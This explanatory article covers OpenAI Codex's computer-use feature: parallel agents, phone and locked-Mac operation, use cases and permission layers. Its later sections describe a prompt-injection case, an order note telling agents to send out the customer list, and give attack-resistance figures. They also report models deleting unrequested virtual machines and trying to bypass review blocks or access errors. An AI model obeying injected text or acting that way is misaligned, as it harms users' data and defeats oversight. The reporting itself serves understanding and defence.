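*Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) suggests supervising the task from a phone or running Codex in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop. The phone lets the user leave the desk, but it doesn't free the PC for other work, and the PC has to stay unlocked and online. A virtual machine does free the PC, because the agent has a separate pointer and focus, but the user has to install the necessary apps and sign in to them again inside it. Cua had recommended the same kind of separation to its users before it built Cua Driver.

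Background control seems possible on Windows. Cua's documentation lists it as a feature of Cua Driver on Windows, where the tool uses the system's accessibility functions and sends messages to a particular window. The description that The Tech Outlook repeats gives no reason for OpenAI's different approach. The most likely explanation is that the Mac feature grew out of Sky, whose developers had worked specifically on macOS, and that OpenAI chose to release a simpler Windows version before building an equivalent.

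## Several agents on one Mac, and work while the user is away

Background control also lets several agents work on one Mac at once, as long as they use different apps. They still share the user's accounts, files and settings. Since May 2026, users have been able to start and supervise this work from a phone, and an optional setting lets Codex keep working after the Mac locks.

### Separate tasks in separate apps

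In FindTube's transcript of OpenAI's demonstration video, Ari Weinstein asked Codex to set up a virtual machine in an app called UTM. While UTM was downloading macOS, he asked for music to work to in Spotify and a reminder to look through his tax documents that evening. Codex handled both without taking over his cursor. It had little left to do in UTM by then, so the video mostly shows Codex starting new jobs while the download ran.

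Viticci's test for MacStories is a better example of parallel work. In one request, he asked Codex to look through certain Slack channels, his timeline in Ivory (an app for the social network Mastodon) and the news feeds in Unread, and to summarise anything interesting. While he did his email, Codex used parallel cursors to scroll and click around the three apps, then wrote one report covering all of them. Viticci admitted he could have scrolled through the apps himself, but thought the result was pretty good for something that happened in the background.

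He didn't time the test or say whether Codex missed anything. It is also unclear whether three agents were working or one agent was switching between three cursors.

The task suited parallel work because Codex only had to read, and its work in Slack didn't depend on what it found in Ivory. Parallel agents would help much less with copying unpaid invoices from the shop's old invoicing program into a spreadsheet, because the agent filling in the spreadsheet would have to wait for the one reading the invoices.

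### What the agents share

Each agent has its own conversation and a cursor that the user can watch. An agent working on code can also have its own copy of the project, which OpenAI's *Codex app features* calls a worktree.

Agents working in the same ordinary Mac app have no comparable separation. If one agent marks invoices as paid while another copies the unpaid ones into a spreadsheet, the contents of the spreadsheet will depend on which agent reached each invoice first. If one changes the app's date format, the other will see the new format too. OpenAI warns that computer use can affect apps and the system outside the project, and that these changes may not appear in Codex's review pane until the app saves them to a file the project tracks. A message sent in Slack might never appear in the pane.

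The clipboard could also cause accidents. A Mac user's apps normally share one clipboard, and OpenAI lists the clipboard among the things Codex can use in an app. If an agent copies an invoice number and the user copies a paragraph from an email before the agent pastes, the paragraph will end up in the invoice field. Codex can probably avoid this in many cases by typing the number or setting the field's value directly. OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention whether Codex restores what the user had copied.

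All the agents also use the same processor and memory, although the language model itself runs on OpenAI's servers. Users have reported several performance problems, but none of these reports is about agents running in parallel:

- The user who complained about repeated launches in *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes* counted 30 dead processes after 55 seconds.
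- Aident's *Codex Threads Take 5 Seconds to Open* links slow-opening threads to computer use. It suggests opening some old threads before and after a harmless computer-use task to see whether only the later ones are slow. Aident promotes its own alternative to computer use in the same article.
- In *Very high GPU usage when Codex is active window*, a user measured about 70% activity on the graphics processor while Codex's window was idle but in front. Someone working in another app might not have this problem.

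Published accounts of two agents colliding are much harder to find, perhaps because collisions are rare or because few people run several computer-use tasks at once.

### Two agents and a user in one browser

Suppose the shop's owner is answering customers in Chrome while one agent tests the checkout page and another collects prices from a supplier's website. Both agents could use Chrome too, but they would probably interfere with each other.

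If Codex activates background windows as Bridge's tool does, a click by one agent could send what the owner or the other agent is typing to a different window, because Chrome has only one key window. One agent could also switch tabs in a window that the other has just read, leaving the other agent with an outdated list of controls.

The three would also share Chrome's cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise a visitor. Products that the first agent puts in the basket could appear when the owner opens the shop in another tab. OpenAI warns that websites may treat Codex's signed-in actions as the user's own.

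OpenAI advises giving Codex a different browser, so the owner could keep Chrome and assign Safari to one agent and Firefox to the other. Each browser has its own windows and cookies, so the owner may have to sign in again. If the owner and an agent sign in to the same shop account, they may still share a basket.

Browser tools are another option. Jason Liu of OpenAI writes in jxnl.co's *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (2026) that the Codex extension for Chrome can keep working in its own group of tabs while he uses Chrome elsewhere. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the built-in browser keeps its cookies and sign-ins separate from Chrome's.

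| Where the agent works | Likely effect on the user's browsing in Chrome | Sign-ins available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, through computer use | Can compete for focus | The user's Chrome sign-ins |
| Another browser, through computer use | Little or none | Those saved in that browser |
| The built-in browser | Little or none | Its own |
| Chrome, through the extension | Little, if the user stays out of the agent's tabs | The user's Chrome sign-ins |

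OpenAI has said less about two agents using the same app. In its main documentation, it tells users to give Codex "one clear target app or flow at a time" and to cancel a task if Codex starts using the wrong window, but doesn't explain what happens when two tasks need the same app.

A more specific warning comes second-hand from Daniel Vaughan, who runs a website about Codex. In *Codex App Computer Use*, Vaughan (2026) writes that an OpenAI guide called *Use your computer with Codex* tells users not to run two computer-use tasks in the same app at the same time. He explains that the agents would compete for the window and misjudge its state. In *Codex Computer Use and Locked Mac Remote Desktop*, published a month later, he writes that Codex "cannot" run two such tasks in the same app, but he describes no error message or other sign that the software prevents it. It is therefore safer to treat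 the limit as advice that the user has to follow.

Anthropic sets a stricter limit in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic, the first session to use the computer takes a lock and keeps it until the session exits, even if its task finishes earlier. A second session that tries gets an error naming the session that holds the lock. The lock prevents sessions from colliding, but it also rules out the kind of parallel work that Viticci tried. Claude Code also hides other visible apps while it works, except the terminal window.

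### Starting and steering tasks from a phone

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT mobile app for iPhone and Android. The work still runs on the Mac. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* describes how the phone app loads the live state of the connected machine, including its active threads and approval requests. The user can start a task, answer a question or change the instructions while a task is running.

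To connect a phone, the user scans a QR code shown on the Mac and confirms that both devices use the same ChatGPT account and workspace (OpenAI, *Remote connections*). OpenAI initially required the Mac to be awake, online and running the Codex app. The settings include an option to keep the Mac awake.

iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT mobile gets remote Codex controls* reports that the phone receives screenshots, test results and the output of commands, while files and credentials stay on the Mac. Vaughan, in *Codex Remote GA* (2026), goes further and writes that source code never leaves the Mac. That is too strong, because Vaughan also lists diffs, which show changed lines of code, among the things sent to the phone. Similarly, a screenshot of the invoicing program could show customers' names and addresses even though the invoice files stay where they are.

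At first, computer use needed an unlocked Mac even with phone access, as TestingCatalog's *Codex can now control other desktop devices via Computer Use* (2026) pointed out two days after the launch. Vaughan had written in April that a scheduled computer-use task would fail silently if the Mac locked. The requirement was awkward for long jobs. When Viticci had Codex install and test dozens of shortcuts, the job was still running after six hours.

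### How locked use works

OpenAI announced locked use on 21 May. It is off by default. Turning it on installs an authorization plug-in, a type of component that Apple allows to take part in unlocking a Mac. OpenAI says other apps cannot use the plug-in to unlock the computer.

Suppose the shop's owner has locked the Mac and gone out, then asks Codex from a phone to check the invoicing program. According to OpenAI's documentation, this is what happens:

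1. Codex receives the request and tries to use the program.
2. Before unlocking the Mac, Codex checks that the attempt belongs to an active, trusted computer-use turn. A turn is the work that Codex does between a user's message and its final reply.
3. If the check succeeds, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac. The authorisation is short-lived and applies only to that attempt.
4. Codex covers every display and blocks local use while it operates the program.
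5. If Codex detects someone using the keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again. It won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand.

The picture in OpenAI's announcement showed a screen with the words "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press a key or click to unlock, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked*. OpenAI says the feature works with the screen off. The Mac must still be awake, because Codex has to keep running and stay connected to the phone.

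The heise article *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* notes that people who wanted to use the feature remotely previously had to leave the Mac unlocked, which was insecure. Locked use should be safer, because a passer-by would find the displays covered and would lock the Mac by touching it. It is still riskier than leaving the Mac locked without Codex, because the desktop is unlocked behind the cover and its safety depends on OpenAI's software working as described. The most popular reader comment on the MacRumors article was sarcastic about giving an AI company this much control over a locked laptop.

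OpenAI does not say exactly how long the authorisation lasts, or explain in its documentation what happens to other agents when someone touches the keyboard. Since the whole Mac locks, they would presumably lose access to their apps too. A cleaner who bumped the mouse could therefore stop a whole night's work in desktop apps, and the owner would have to return to unlock the Mac.

### Supervision from a distance

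A user at the Mac can watch Codex's cursor and step in as soon as it opens the wrong window. With locked use, the displays are covered, so the user has to rely on what appears on their phone. Codex can still ask for approval there, but a user who isn't looking at the phone may not notice a mistake right away.

This hardly matters for some jobs. Vaughan suggests having Codex test an iPhone app overnight in a simulator on a locked Mac and take screenshots of any layout problems. If Codex presses the wrong button in a test version, the developer can usually start again in the morning.

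Jason Liu says he left Codex to handle an Amazon support chat about a stolen package. Amazon had told him he would have to wait about 25 minutes to speak to a person, so he told Codex to check the chat every five minutes, then every minute once someone joined, and to do its best to get a refund. Codex had obtained the refund by the time he came back from a shower. He doesn't say whether the Mac was locked.

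In the same jxnl.co article, the writer says he usually lets computer use research and draft, but stays present for payments, credentials, account changes and security settings. Getting a refund is not quite the same as making a payment, but Codex was still negotiating about money in his name while he was out of the room.

OpenAI advises users to stay present for tasks involving accounts, payments or credentials, and to avoid tasks that need secrets unless they are there to approve each step. OpenAI doesn't specify in its documentation whether approving steps from a phone counts as being present. A phone may be enough to approve a purchase if the screenshot clearly shows the price and seller, but it is a poor substitute for watching the Mac if the user has to work out how Codex got to that page.

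## What it is for: testing apps, refining interfaces and using software without an API

When OpenAI announced background computer use, it said developers could use the feature to test apps, refine the frontend (the visible part) of a website or app, and work in apps that have no API. Computer use doesn't suit all three tasks equally well, and for websites, OpenAI's documentation recommends other tools first.

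### Testing an app by using it

One of OpenAI's sample requests concerns a bug in onboarding, the screens new users go through before they can start using an app. Codex has to open the app, reproduce the bug and fix the smallest piece of code that causes it, going through the same screens again after each change.

OpenAI doesn't say what the bug is. Suppose it is in a budgeting app for the Mac that asks new users for their name and then their currency. Anyone who goes back from the currency screen to check their name finds that the Continue button has turned grey, and they are stuck. Codex might deal with it like this:

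1. It opens the app, types a name, clicks Continue, goes back and sees that the button is now disabled.
2. It looks in the code for whatever enables the button, and finds that the app checks the name only when the user types, not when the screen reappears.
3. It adds the missing check and runs a command that builds a new version of the app.
4. It opens the new version and repeats the same steps, including going back. If the button is still grey, it returns to the code.

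The first step matters because a successful run after the change would be weak evidence of a fix if Codex had never managed to turn the button grey. Codex also has to start from the same state each time. Onboarding usually appears only when someone first opens an app, so Codex would have to clear the app's saved settings before the second run, or the app might skip those screens. OpenAI's *QA your app with Computer Use* advises describing the account state and test data at the start if they could affect the result.

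A typical command-line test would probably miss this bug. It might give the name "Ana" to the function that checks names and confirm that the function accepts it. The function works, so the test passes, but the app doesn't call the function when the screen reappears. Developers can also write automated tests that click through an interface, but somebody has to think of including the step of going back, and the tests may need rewriting when the screens change.

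In Raw Signal, the developer of a desktop app called Msty Claw describes a problem Codex found that is easy to overlook. While testing a new feature that let users add several folders, Codex created two folders named "docs" in different places and found that the app cut off the rest of each folder's path, so a user couldn't tell them apart. Nothing had crashed, and a test that added two folders and counted them would have passed.

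For these tests, the developer asks the Codex session that built a feature to write a test plan, including edge cases, then gives the plan to a separate computer-use session. The second session can also read the code to work out whether odd behaviour is intentional. The plan may omit anything the first session misunderstood about the feature. The developer also does a quick manual check and doesn't think Codex replaces other testing.

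The podcaster Claire Vo used Codex to test the onboarding of her product. Codex found 11 issues, including one high-severity blocker, and produced a Google Sheet with screenshots, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Computer and browser use in Codex (5 real examples)*. It is hard to judge how useful the test was without knowing how many of the issues were real and how many a human tester would have found on the same screens.

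Vo gets better results from short requests than from detailed step-by-step instructions. OpenAI suggests a fairly long prompt that names the parts of the app to test and asks for each bug's severity and the steps to reproduce it. The two approaches are compatible, because OpenAI's prompt still leaves the individual clicks to Codex.

Codex can test iPhone apps too. In a longer version of his post about computer use, in AI Radar's *Codex 操控电脑的三种方式*, Jason Liu has Codex reproduce an onboarding bug through iPhone Mirroring, Apple's app for operating a phone from a window on the Mac. For apps running in a simulated iPhone, OpenAI also suggests XcodeBuildMCP, a structured tool, so developers may not need computer use to test them.

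### From an overflowing button to a second look

Some faults appear only once a browser has rendered the page. OpenAI's *In-app browser* includes a sample request about a settings page, running locally, where some controls overflow their space. Codex has to reproduce the problem and fix only those controls.

Suppose the label on a "Save changes" button runs past the button's edge on a phone. The code makes the button 90 pixels wide, which isn't obviously wrong, because whether the label fits depends on the font and the wording. Codex can open the page at phone width and take a screenshot. It can also run a read-only script on the page, for example to measure the button and its label. It then edits the code so that the button can grow, reloads the page and looks again. It should also check the page at desktop width, in case the wider button has pushed something else out of place.

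The user can click an element in the browser and leave a comment on it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants a button's label to stay on one line if it fits, and otherwise to wrap without changing the surrounding card's height. Codex receives the comment with a screenshot and details of the element, so the user doesn't have to explain which button they mean.

Comments are probably most valuable for matters of taste. Codex can measure whether a label fits, but a comment like "this hierarchy is backwards", an example Jason Liu gives on jxnl.co, is a judgement about what a visitor should notice first.

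None of this requires computer use, even though OpenAI listed frontend work among the feature's uses. OpenAI advises developers to try the in-app browser first for web apps they are building on their own machines. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, this keeps the work inside Codex and doesn't involve the user's Chrome profile.

The in-app browser probably has a technical advantage too, because it lets Codex inspect the page directly, whereas computer use would rely on a screenshot and Chrome's sometimes unreliable accessibility tree.

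Computer use is still useful for frontend work on programs that don't run in a browser, such as Msty Claw. It could also open a website in Safari to look for a bug that appears only there.

### Filling the gaps in other tools

Computer use can complete a job that an agent otherwise does with files and commands, as in Federico Viticci's Shortcuts project for MacStories. Viticci was developing Shortcuts Playground, a skill that lets coding agents create automations for Apple's Shortcuts app from plain-language descriptions. An agent could make the files without using the screen, but testing each new shortcut properly required adding it to the Shortcuts app. When a shortcut didn't work, Viticci gave Codex the result, often with screenshots, and asked what had gone wrong.

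In April, he asked Codex to do the installing and testing as well. Codex clicked the files in Finder, installed dozens of shortcuts, opened each one and checked its output. It then began working out what had failed so it could improve the skill's instructions. This job was still running after six hours when he described it in MacStories.

Viticci released the Shortcuts Playground plugin in May. By then, several agents, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, had made and tested 1,000 shortcuts, according to MacStories' *Introducing Shortcuts Playground*. He estimates that the plugin gets users about 90% of the way to a working shortcut, and he recommends checking every result. This rough estimate doesn't measure how well computer use works. The agents sometimes tested a shortcut with Apple's `shortcuts` command instead of clicking through the app.

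Shortcuts is therefore at least partly open to other programs, and computer use helped by covering steps that would otherwise have needed a person. Jason Liu describes a smaller gap of this kind. Codex had read feedback in Slack, changed a video and rendered a new version, but the Slack integration couldn't upload files. Codex used computer use to click "Add file" and post the video.

AppleScript can have similar gaps. Viticci asked both Codex and Personal Computer, an agent from Perplexity, to play the latest album by a band whose name he had forgotten. Both identified the band, but Perplexity's agent couldn't press Play through AppleScript. Codex opened the album in the Music app and pressed the button.

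The shop's old invoicing program is a harder case because Codex would have to read every unpaid invoice in its window. It could still create the spreadsheet with ordinary commands.

If the owner needs the same spreadsheet every month, Record & Replay may help by turning a workflow the user demonstrates on the Mac into a skill. OpenAI advises users to edit the skill to add preferences that the demonstration couldn't show, such as how they name files. Codex presumably still has to click through the program each month, since Record & Replay is unavailable when an organisation turns off computer use.

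### Errands that involve no code

Getting a refund for Jason Liu's stolen package was well suited to Codex because most of the job was waiting. Liu combined computer use with two other features, a Goal that specified the refund as the result he wanted and an automation that woke the thread at intervals to check whether anyone from Amazon had joined the chat. Without the automation, he might have had to keep returning to the chat and telling Codex when to continue.

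He also asked other people for the most ambitious things they had done with computer use. One had applied for a Schengen visa, another paid monthly Airbnb taxes through a county website, and a third had repaired a virus-infected PC. People asked for their most ambitious achievements are unlikely to report many failures. Jason Liu also has an interest in the product's success, since he recently joined OpenAI to work with developers, according to Huxiu's *洗个澡功夫，Codex 替我跟售后把退款要了回来* (2026).

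OpenAI's examples have become more ordinary. In its guide for the ChatGPT desktop app, OpenAI suggests finding the over-budget categories in a Numbers spreadsheet or choosing a quiet playlist in Spotify. A person could do either in a few minutes, so the main benefit is that they can do something else in the meantime.

### Which tool to try first

Jason Liu's rule is to use "the narrowest tool that can finish the job". Together with OpenAI's advice, it gives roughly this order:

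| Tool | When to use it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin or MCP server | The app or service has one that can do the job | It requests the data or action directly |
| In-app browser | Local web apps and public pages | It doesn't use the user's Chrome profile |
| Chrome extension | Sites where the user is already signed in | It can use existing sign-ins, tabs and browser extensions |
| Computer use | Mac apps, system settings and steps that the other tools can't do | It needs only a graphical interface |

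A Slack plugin can fetch a specific conversation. With computer use, Codex would have to find the right channel, scroll to the conversation and read what was on the screen. Jason Liu points out in the version on AI Radar that a plugin's actions are also easier to check afterwards. A single request to close a GitHub ticket is much easier to understand than a series of clicks on GitHub's website.

The Chrome extension comes before computer use because it can keep track of several tabs as parts of one task. It also doesn't give Codex access to the rest of the desktop, although working in the user's signed-in accounts has its own risks. Computer use is usually the slowest of the four because Codex has to look at the app again after each action.

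OpenAI says Codex can switch between plugins, Chrome and the in-app browser as a task requires. Users can also name a tool in their request by typing @Browser, @Chrome or @Computer. Jason Liu keeps his preferences in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for Codex.

If he only needs to show Codex something, he sends it the front window as an Appshot, which works much like Sky's Skyshots.

Codex can also use several tools in one task. Jason Liu opened a post on X in the in-app browser and asked Codex to investigate the discussion. Codex identified the post from the page, then used a command-line tool to retrieve 38 replies, including some that weren't visible on the page.

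In the spring, the in-app browser couldn't open pages that required signing in. The built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app now can, but OpenAI still recommends Chrome for tasks that need the user's existing session, tabs or extensions.

Structured tools are also becoming available for more tasks. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that websites can now offer tools for jobs such as updating a shopping cart, so the agent doesn't have to rely only on clicking and typing. These tools work only in the built-in browser and on sites that provide them. OpenAI has also released plugins for iCloud Calendar and Mail, according to MacStories' *Posts tagged with "AI"*. Someone who keeps appointments in iCloud may no longer need Codex to click through Apple's Calendar app.

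### Most of the common work was in the browser

OpenAI released the Chrome extension on 7 May 2026, three weeks after computer use. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension*, the company had found that most of the common workflows took place in the browser. OpenAI said in a statement in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Codex to Google Chrome* that the extension would help developers with tasks such as inspecting logs and testing web apps, and help other users with documents, dashboards and customer databases.

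Vo's examples fit this pattern. Besides testing her product, she had Codex go through her LinkedIn inbox, add ten items of clothing to a shopping cart and create Google Sheets. iPhone Mirroring is the clearest exception on her list. Codex could probably have handled even the refund through the Chrome extension, since Amazon's support chat is available on its website.

For everyday work, most people probably don't need an agent that can control the whole desktop, especially now that the browser tools exist. But OpenAI published no figures and reported only on the most common workflows, so many rarer ones outside the browser may still add up to a lot of work. Some of the browser work that OpenAI saw also reflected a gap in its own tools, because before the extension came out, computer use was the obvious choice for a signed-in website without a plugin.

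How often people use something is also a poor guide to how much they need it. A shop that opens an old invoicing program once a month would hardly affect OpenAI's statistics, and nobody is likely to write a plugin for that program. But computer use may be the owner's only alternative to copying the invoices by hand.

Huxiu describes computer use as a fallback and argues that clicking like a person is the slowest and most fragile way for an agent to work. That is fair for jobs like fetching a message or updating a calendar, where the agent only needs to reach the data, but less convincing for testing. A plugin that created a new user's account directly would be faster than going through the onboarding screens, but it would not reveal that the Continue button had turned grey.

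## Permissions and the risks that remain

Codex needs permission from macOS to see and operate other apps, and then asks the user to approve each one. It may ask again before a sensitive action. A separate sandbox restricts Codex's file edits and the commands it runs. The main weakness is that the sandbox doesn't restrict what Codex does by clicking in an approved app.

### Who grants each permission, and for how long

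| Permission | Who grants it | How long it lasts | What it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS Screen Recording and Accessibility | The user, in System Settings | Until the user turns it off | Which apps Codex works in |
| App approval | The user, in Codex | Apparently for the task, or indefinitely with "Always allow" | What Codex does inside the app |
| Confirmation of a sensitive action | The user, when the model asks | Apparently for that action | Anything the model doesn't treat as sensitive |
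| Sandbox | The user, by choosing a permission mode | For that thread, until the user changes it | Clicks and typing in other apps |

The Screen Recording permission lets Codex see an app, and the Accessibility permission lets it click, type and navigate. Both permissions are broad. MacStories explains that Accessibility lets a program read the interface of any open app. macOS therefore gives Codex the same access to a banking app as to Calculator, so OpenAI's own software has to keep Codex out of apps the user hasn't approved.

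A user who chooses "Always allow" for an app won't see the permission request again, but can later remove the app from a list in the settings. Anthropic's Claude Code is stricter. Its app approvals last only for the current session, so a forgotten approval doesn't stay in effect for months.

The ChatGPT desktop app also has a setting that lets ChatGPT use any app. Barry Collins tried it in July 2026 for TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* and found that ChatGPT still prompted him for approval before opening apps or writing files. macOS showed a separate prompt before letting ChatGPT control Keynote.

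The third layer depends on the model's judgement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to follow a confirmation policy, written instructions about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI previously trained a single policy into the model, but can now change the instructions without retraining. The model can still overlook an instruction. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 out of 1 for financial transactions and 0.94 for a general category.

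The sandbox, by contrast, is a technical barrier. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") describes three modes:

- **Ask for approval**, the default, lets Codex edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands. Codex has to ask before it uses the internet or goes outside the workspace.
- **Auto-review** keeps the same boundary, but a second model reviews requests to cross it.
- **Full access** lets Codex edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without approval.

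In July, a bug caused Codex to delete some users' home folders, where a Mac keeps their personal files, while trying to set up a temporary folder. TechFinitive reports that this happened only on computers with full access turned on. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, called it "an honest mistake".

### One task through all four layers

Suppose the shop's owner asks Codex to list the unpaid March invoices in a spreadsheet, then mark as paid any that match a bank statement in the project folder.

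1. The owner turned on Screen Recording and Accessibility weeks ago, so macOS doesn't ask again.
2. Codex asks to use the invoicing program, and the owner chooses "Always allow".
3. Codex reads the statement and creates the spreadsheet with ordinary commands. Both files are in the project folder, so the sandbox permits this without a prompt.
4. Two customers are called Martin. Codex selects the wrong one's invoice and clicks "Mark as paid".

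The first two layers don't stop the last click. The sandbox doesn't either, because the invoicing program makes the change in its own database. The model might prompt the owner for confirmation, but it may not, because the owner requested this kind of change.

Codex's review pane would then show the new spreadsheet but nothing about the invoice. The owner might not notice until the Martin who did pay complains about getting a reminder.

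Codex could unintentionally get around other limits in the same way. By default, it needs approval to run a command that deletes a folder outside the project, but it could presumably drag the same folder to the Bin in Finder if the user has approved Finder. The sandbox normally keeps its commands off the internet, but Codex could send a message through an approved email app.

OpenAI requires approval for any call to an MCP tool whose developer has labelled it destructive. This safeguard is harder to apply to buttons. A "Mark as paid" button has no such label, and a request to click element 14 doesn't show whether the click will open a menu or pay a supplier.

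OpenAI acknowledges the gap, so it recommends narrow tasks. Other products have the same gap. OpenWork warns in its documentation that access to an app can still allow "meaningful changes", such as saved files and sent messages. Users can usually read and undo changes to code, but they often can't take back a sent message.

### What Codex may not operate

Some limits are fixed, and the user can't approve an exception. According to OpenAI, Codex can't:

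- automate terminal apps
- automate Codex itself
- authenticate as an administrator
- approve security and privacy permission prompts.

OpenAI's reason for the first two is that automating these apps could bypass Codex's security policies. If Codex typed a command into a terminal window, the command would run outside the sandbox, with the user's own access to files and the internet. If Codex could click in its own window, it might approve its own requests or switch itself to full access.

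OpenAI gives no reason for the other two, but they probably serve the same purpose. An agent that could enter an administrator's password or click "Allow" on a macOS prompt could give itself more access.

Many code editors have a terminal panel, and OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether the terminal rule prevents Codex from typing in it when the user has approved the editor.

### Instructions hidden in a page or message

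Prompt injection is text placed in a page, file or message to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. It is a problem for computer use because Codex has to read whatever is in an app's window, including text from strangers.

Suppose Codex is summarising new orders, and someone has written in one order's delivery notes that AI agents should send the customer list to an outside address. A person would find this odd, but the model receives the note in the same conversation as the user's request and has to work out that it carries no authority. OpenAI trains its models to prioritise the user's instructions over such text, but the training doesn't always work.

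App approvals limit the damage. If the owner had approved only the invoicing program, Codex would have to ask before opening Mail, and the request might look suspicious. But if the owner had already approved Mail or a browser for a good reason, Codex could use it without that warning.

A signed-in browser increases the risk because the attacker doesn't need a password. The owner may already have signed in to email, the shop's admin page and a bank. The agent can then act in those accounts, so the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it.

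By default, Codex asks for permission for each new website it uses through its Chrome extension. Users can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it or decline. They can also turn off these prompts for all sites, a setting that OpenAI marks as an elevated risk. Codex has to ask every time it uses browser history. The history can include search terms and the addresses of internal company pages, and OpenAI warns that a malicious page could increase the risk of Codex copying this data somewhere it shouldn't go.

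These website approvals may not apply when Codex operates Chrome through computer use. OpenAI's computer-use guide describes approving the browser as an app, but not approving individual websites.

### How often injected instructions work

OpenAI's published results have improved quickly, but they depend heavily on the test. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of attacks in data from connectors (links to services such as email) and 97.8% of attacks in the results of function calls (requests to other tools). OpenAI cautioned that both tests reused some of the model's training data, so they couldn't measure how it would handle new attacks.

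That caution was justified. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a test with stronger attacks on search and function calls, and GPT-5.4 resisted only about 70% of them. The same card includes scores for two models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

| Model | Attacks resisted in connectors | Stronger attacks resisted in search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
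| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The connector column alone may overstate how close OpenAI was to solving the problem by the end of 2025, because the other column suggests that the connector test had become too easy.

Even a model's score on the same test can change between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) listed GPT-5.5's connector score as 96.3% in April, but the July card listed it as 100%. OpenAI notes that its comparisons may use later versions of a model.

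In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped both tests because recent models scored too high on them, and replaced them with one that uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, cutting failures from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach in training, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks.

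The test by Gray Swan, an outside security firm, is probably more informative. The firm used 1,810 attacks from its own collection, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The attacks were meant to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. For each scenario, Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The average was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

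An attacker can put text on many pages or send many messages, and each attempt raises the chance that at least one will work. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 15 would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, show the same effect. Superalign reports that, without Anthropic's extra safeguards, attacks on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with up to 200. With the safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. None of the attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. The two settings differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that an agent can resist attacks when coding and still be vulnerable when using a graphical interface. Both labs have since released more capable models, including OpenAI's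 GPT-6.2.

None of these figures measures the risk of using Codex on a Mac. The connector tests didn't involve a screen, and Gray Swan's average combines computer use with other work. Most pages contain no attack, and app approvals could stop some attacks that succeed in a test, but a real attacker isn't limited to 15 attempts. It seems reasonable to expect Codex to ignore most injected instructions, but not to rely on it to ignore all of them.

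### Mistakes without an attacker

Codex can also do harm while trying to help, as with the two Martins. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and earlier models on tasks in workplace apps for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales. The testers made the instructions ambiguous and included similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe way to finish it. The OpenAI results show how often something went wrong, with and without the confirmation policy:

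| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol, especially for transactions, and a small one to Astra, which was already more careful. It didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. A model can leak data through an action it hasn't identified as sensitive, such as attaching the wrong one of two similar files, so nothing prompts it to request permission.

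OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates are too high to represent ordinary use. They still suggest that the older confirmation scores were too favourable. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions on the older test, but it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the harder cases with the policy in place.

Persistence may be part of the problem. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. In one internal case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and force-removed working copies of code. It later reported that some unsaved work might be gone.

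Astra seems less likely than Sol to try to get around a refusal. In one test, after Auto-review blocked an action, Sol tried to bypass the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. But when the software they were using gave a warning, such as an access error, Astra still looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, down from 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that the tests left out its other safeguards.

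An agent working alongside a person also has to avoid damaging that person's work. In one of OpenAI's tests of long coding tasks, the agent had to reverse its own changes without losing the user's. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 for preserving the user's work and GPT-5.5 scored 0.57. The test involved files rather than apps, but a user and an agent who both edited the shop's invoices would have a similar problem, and they would have no record of changes to help them separate their work.

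### Staying present while working elsewhere

OpenAI advises users to keep tasks narrow, stay present for sensitive ones, and close sensitive apps that Codex doesn't need. It also recommends supervising GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. But much of the appeal of background computer use is that users can do something else while Codex works, and locked use lets them leave the Mac unattended.

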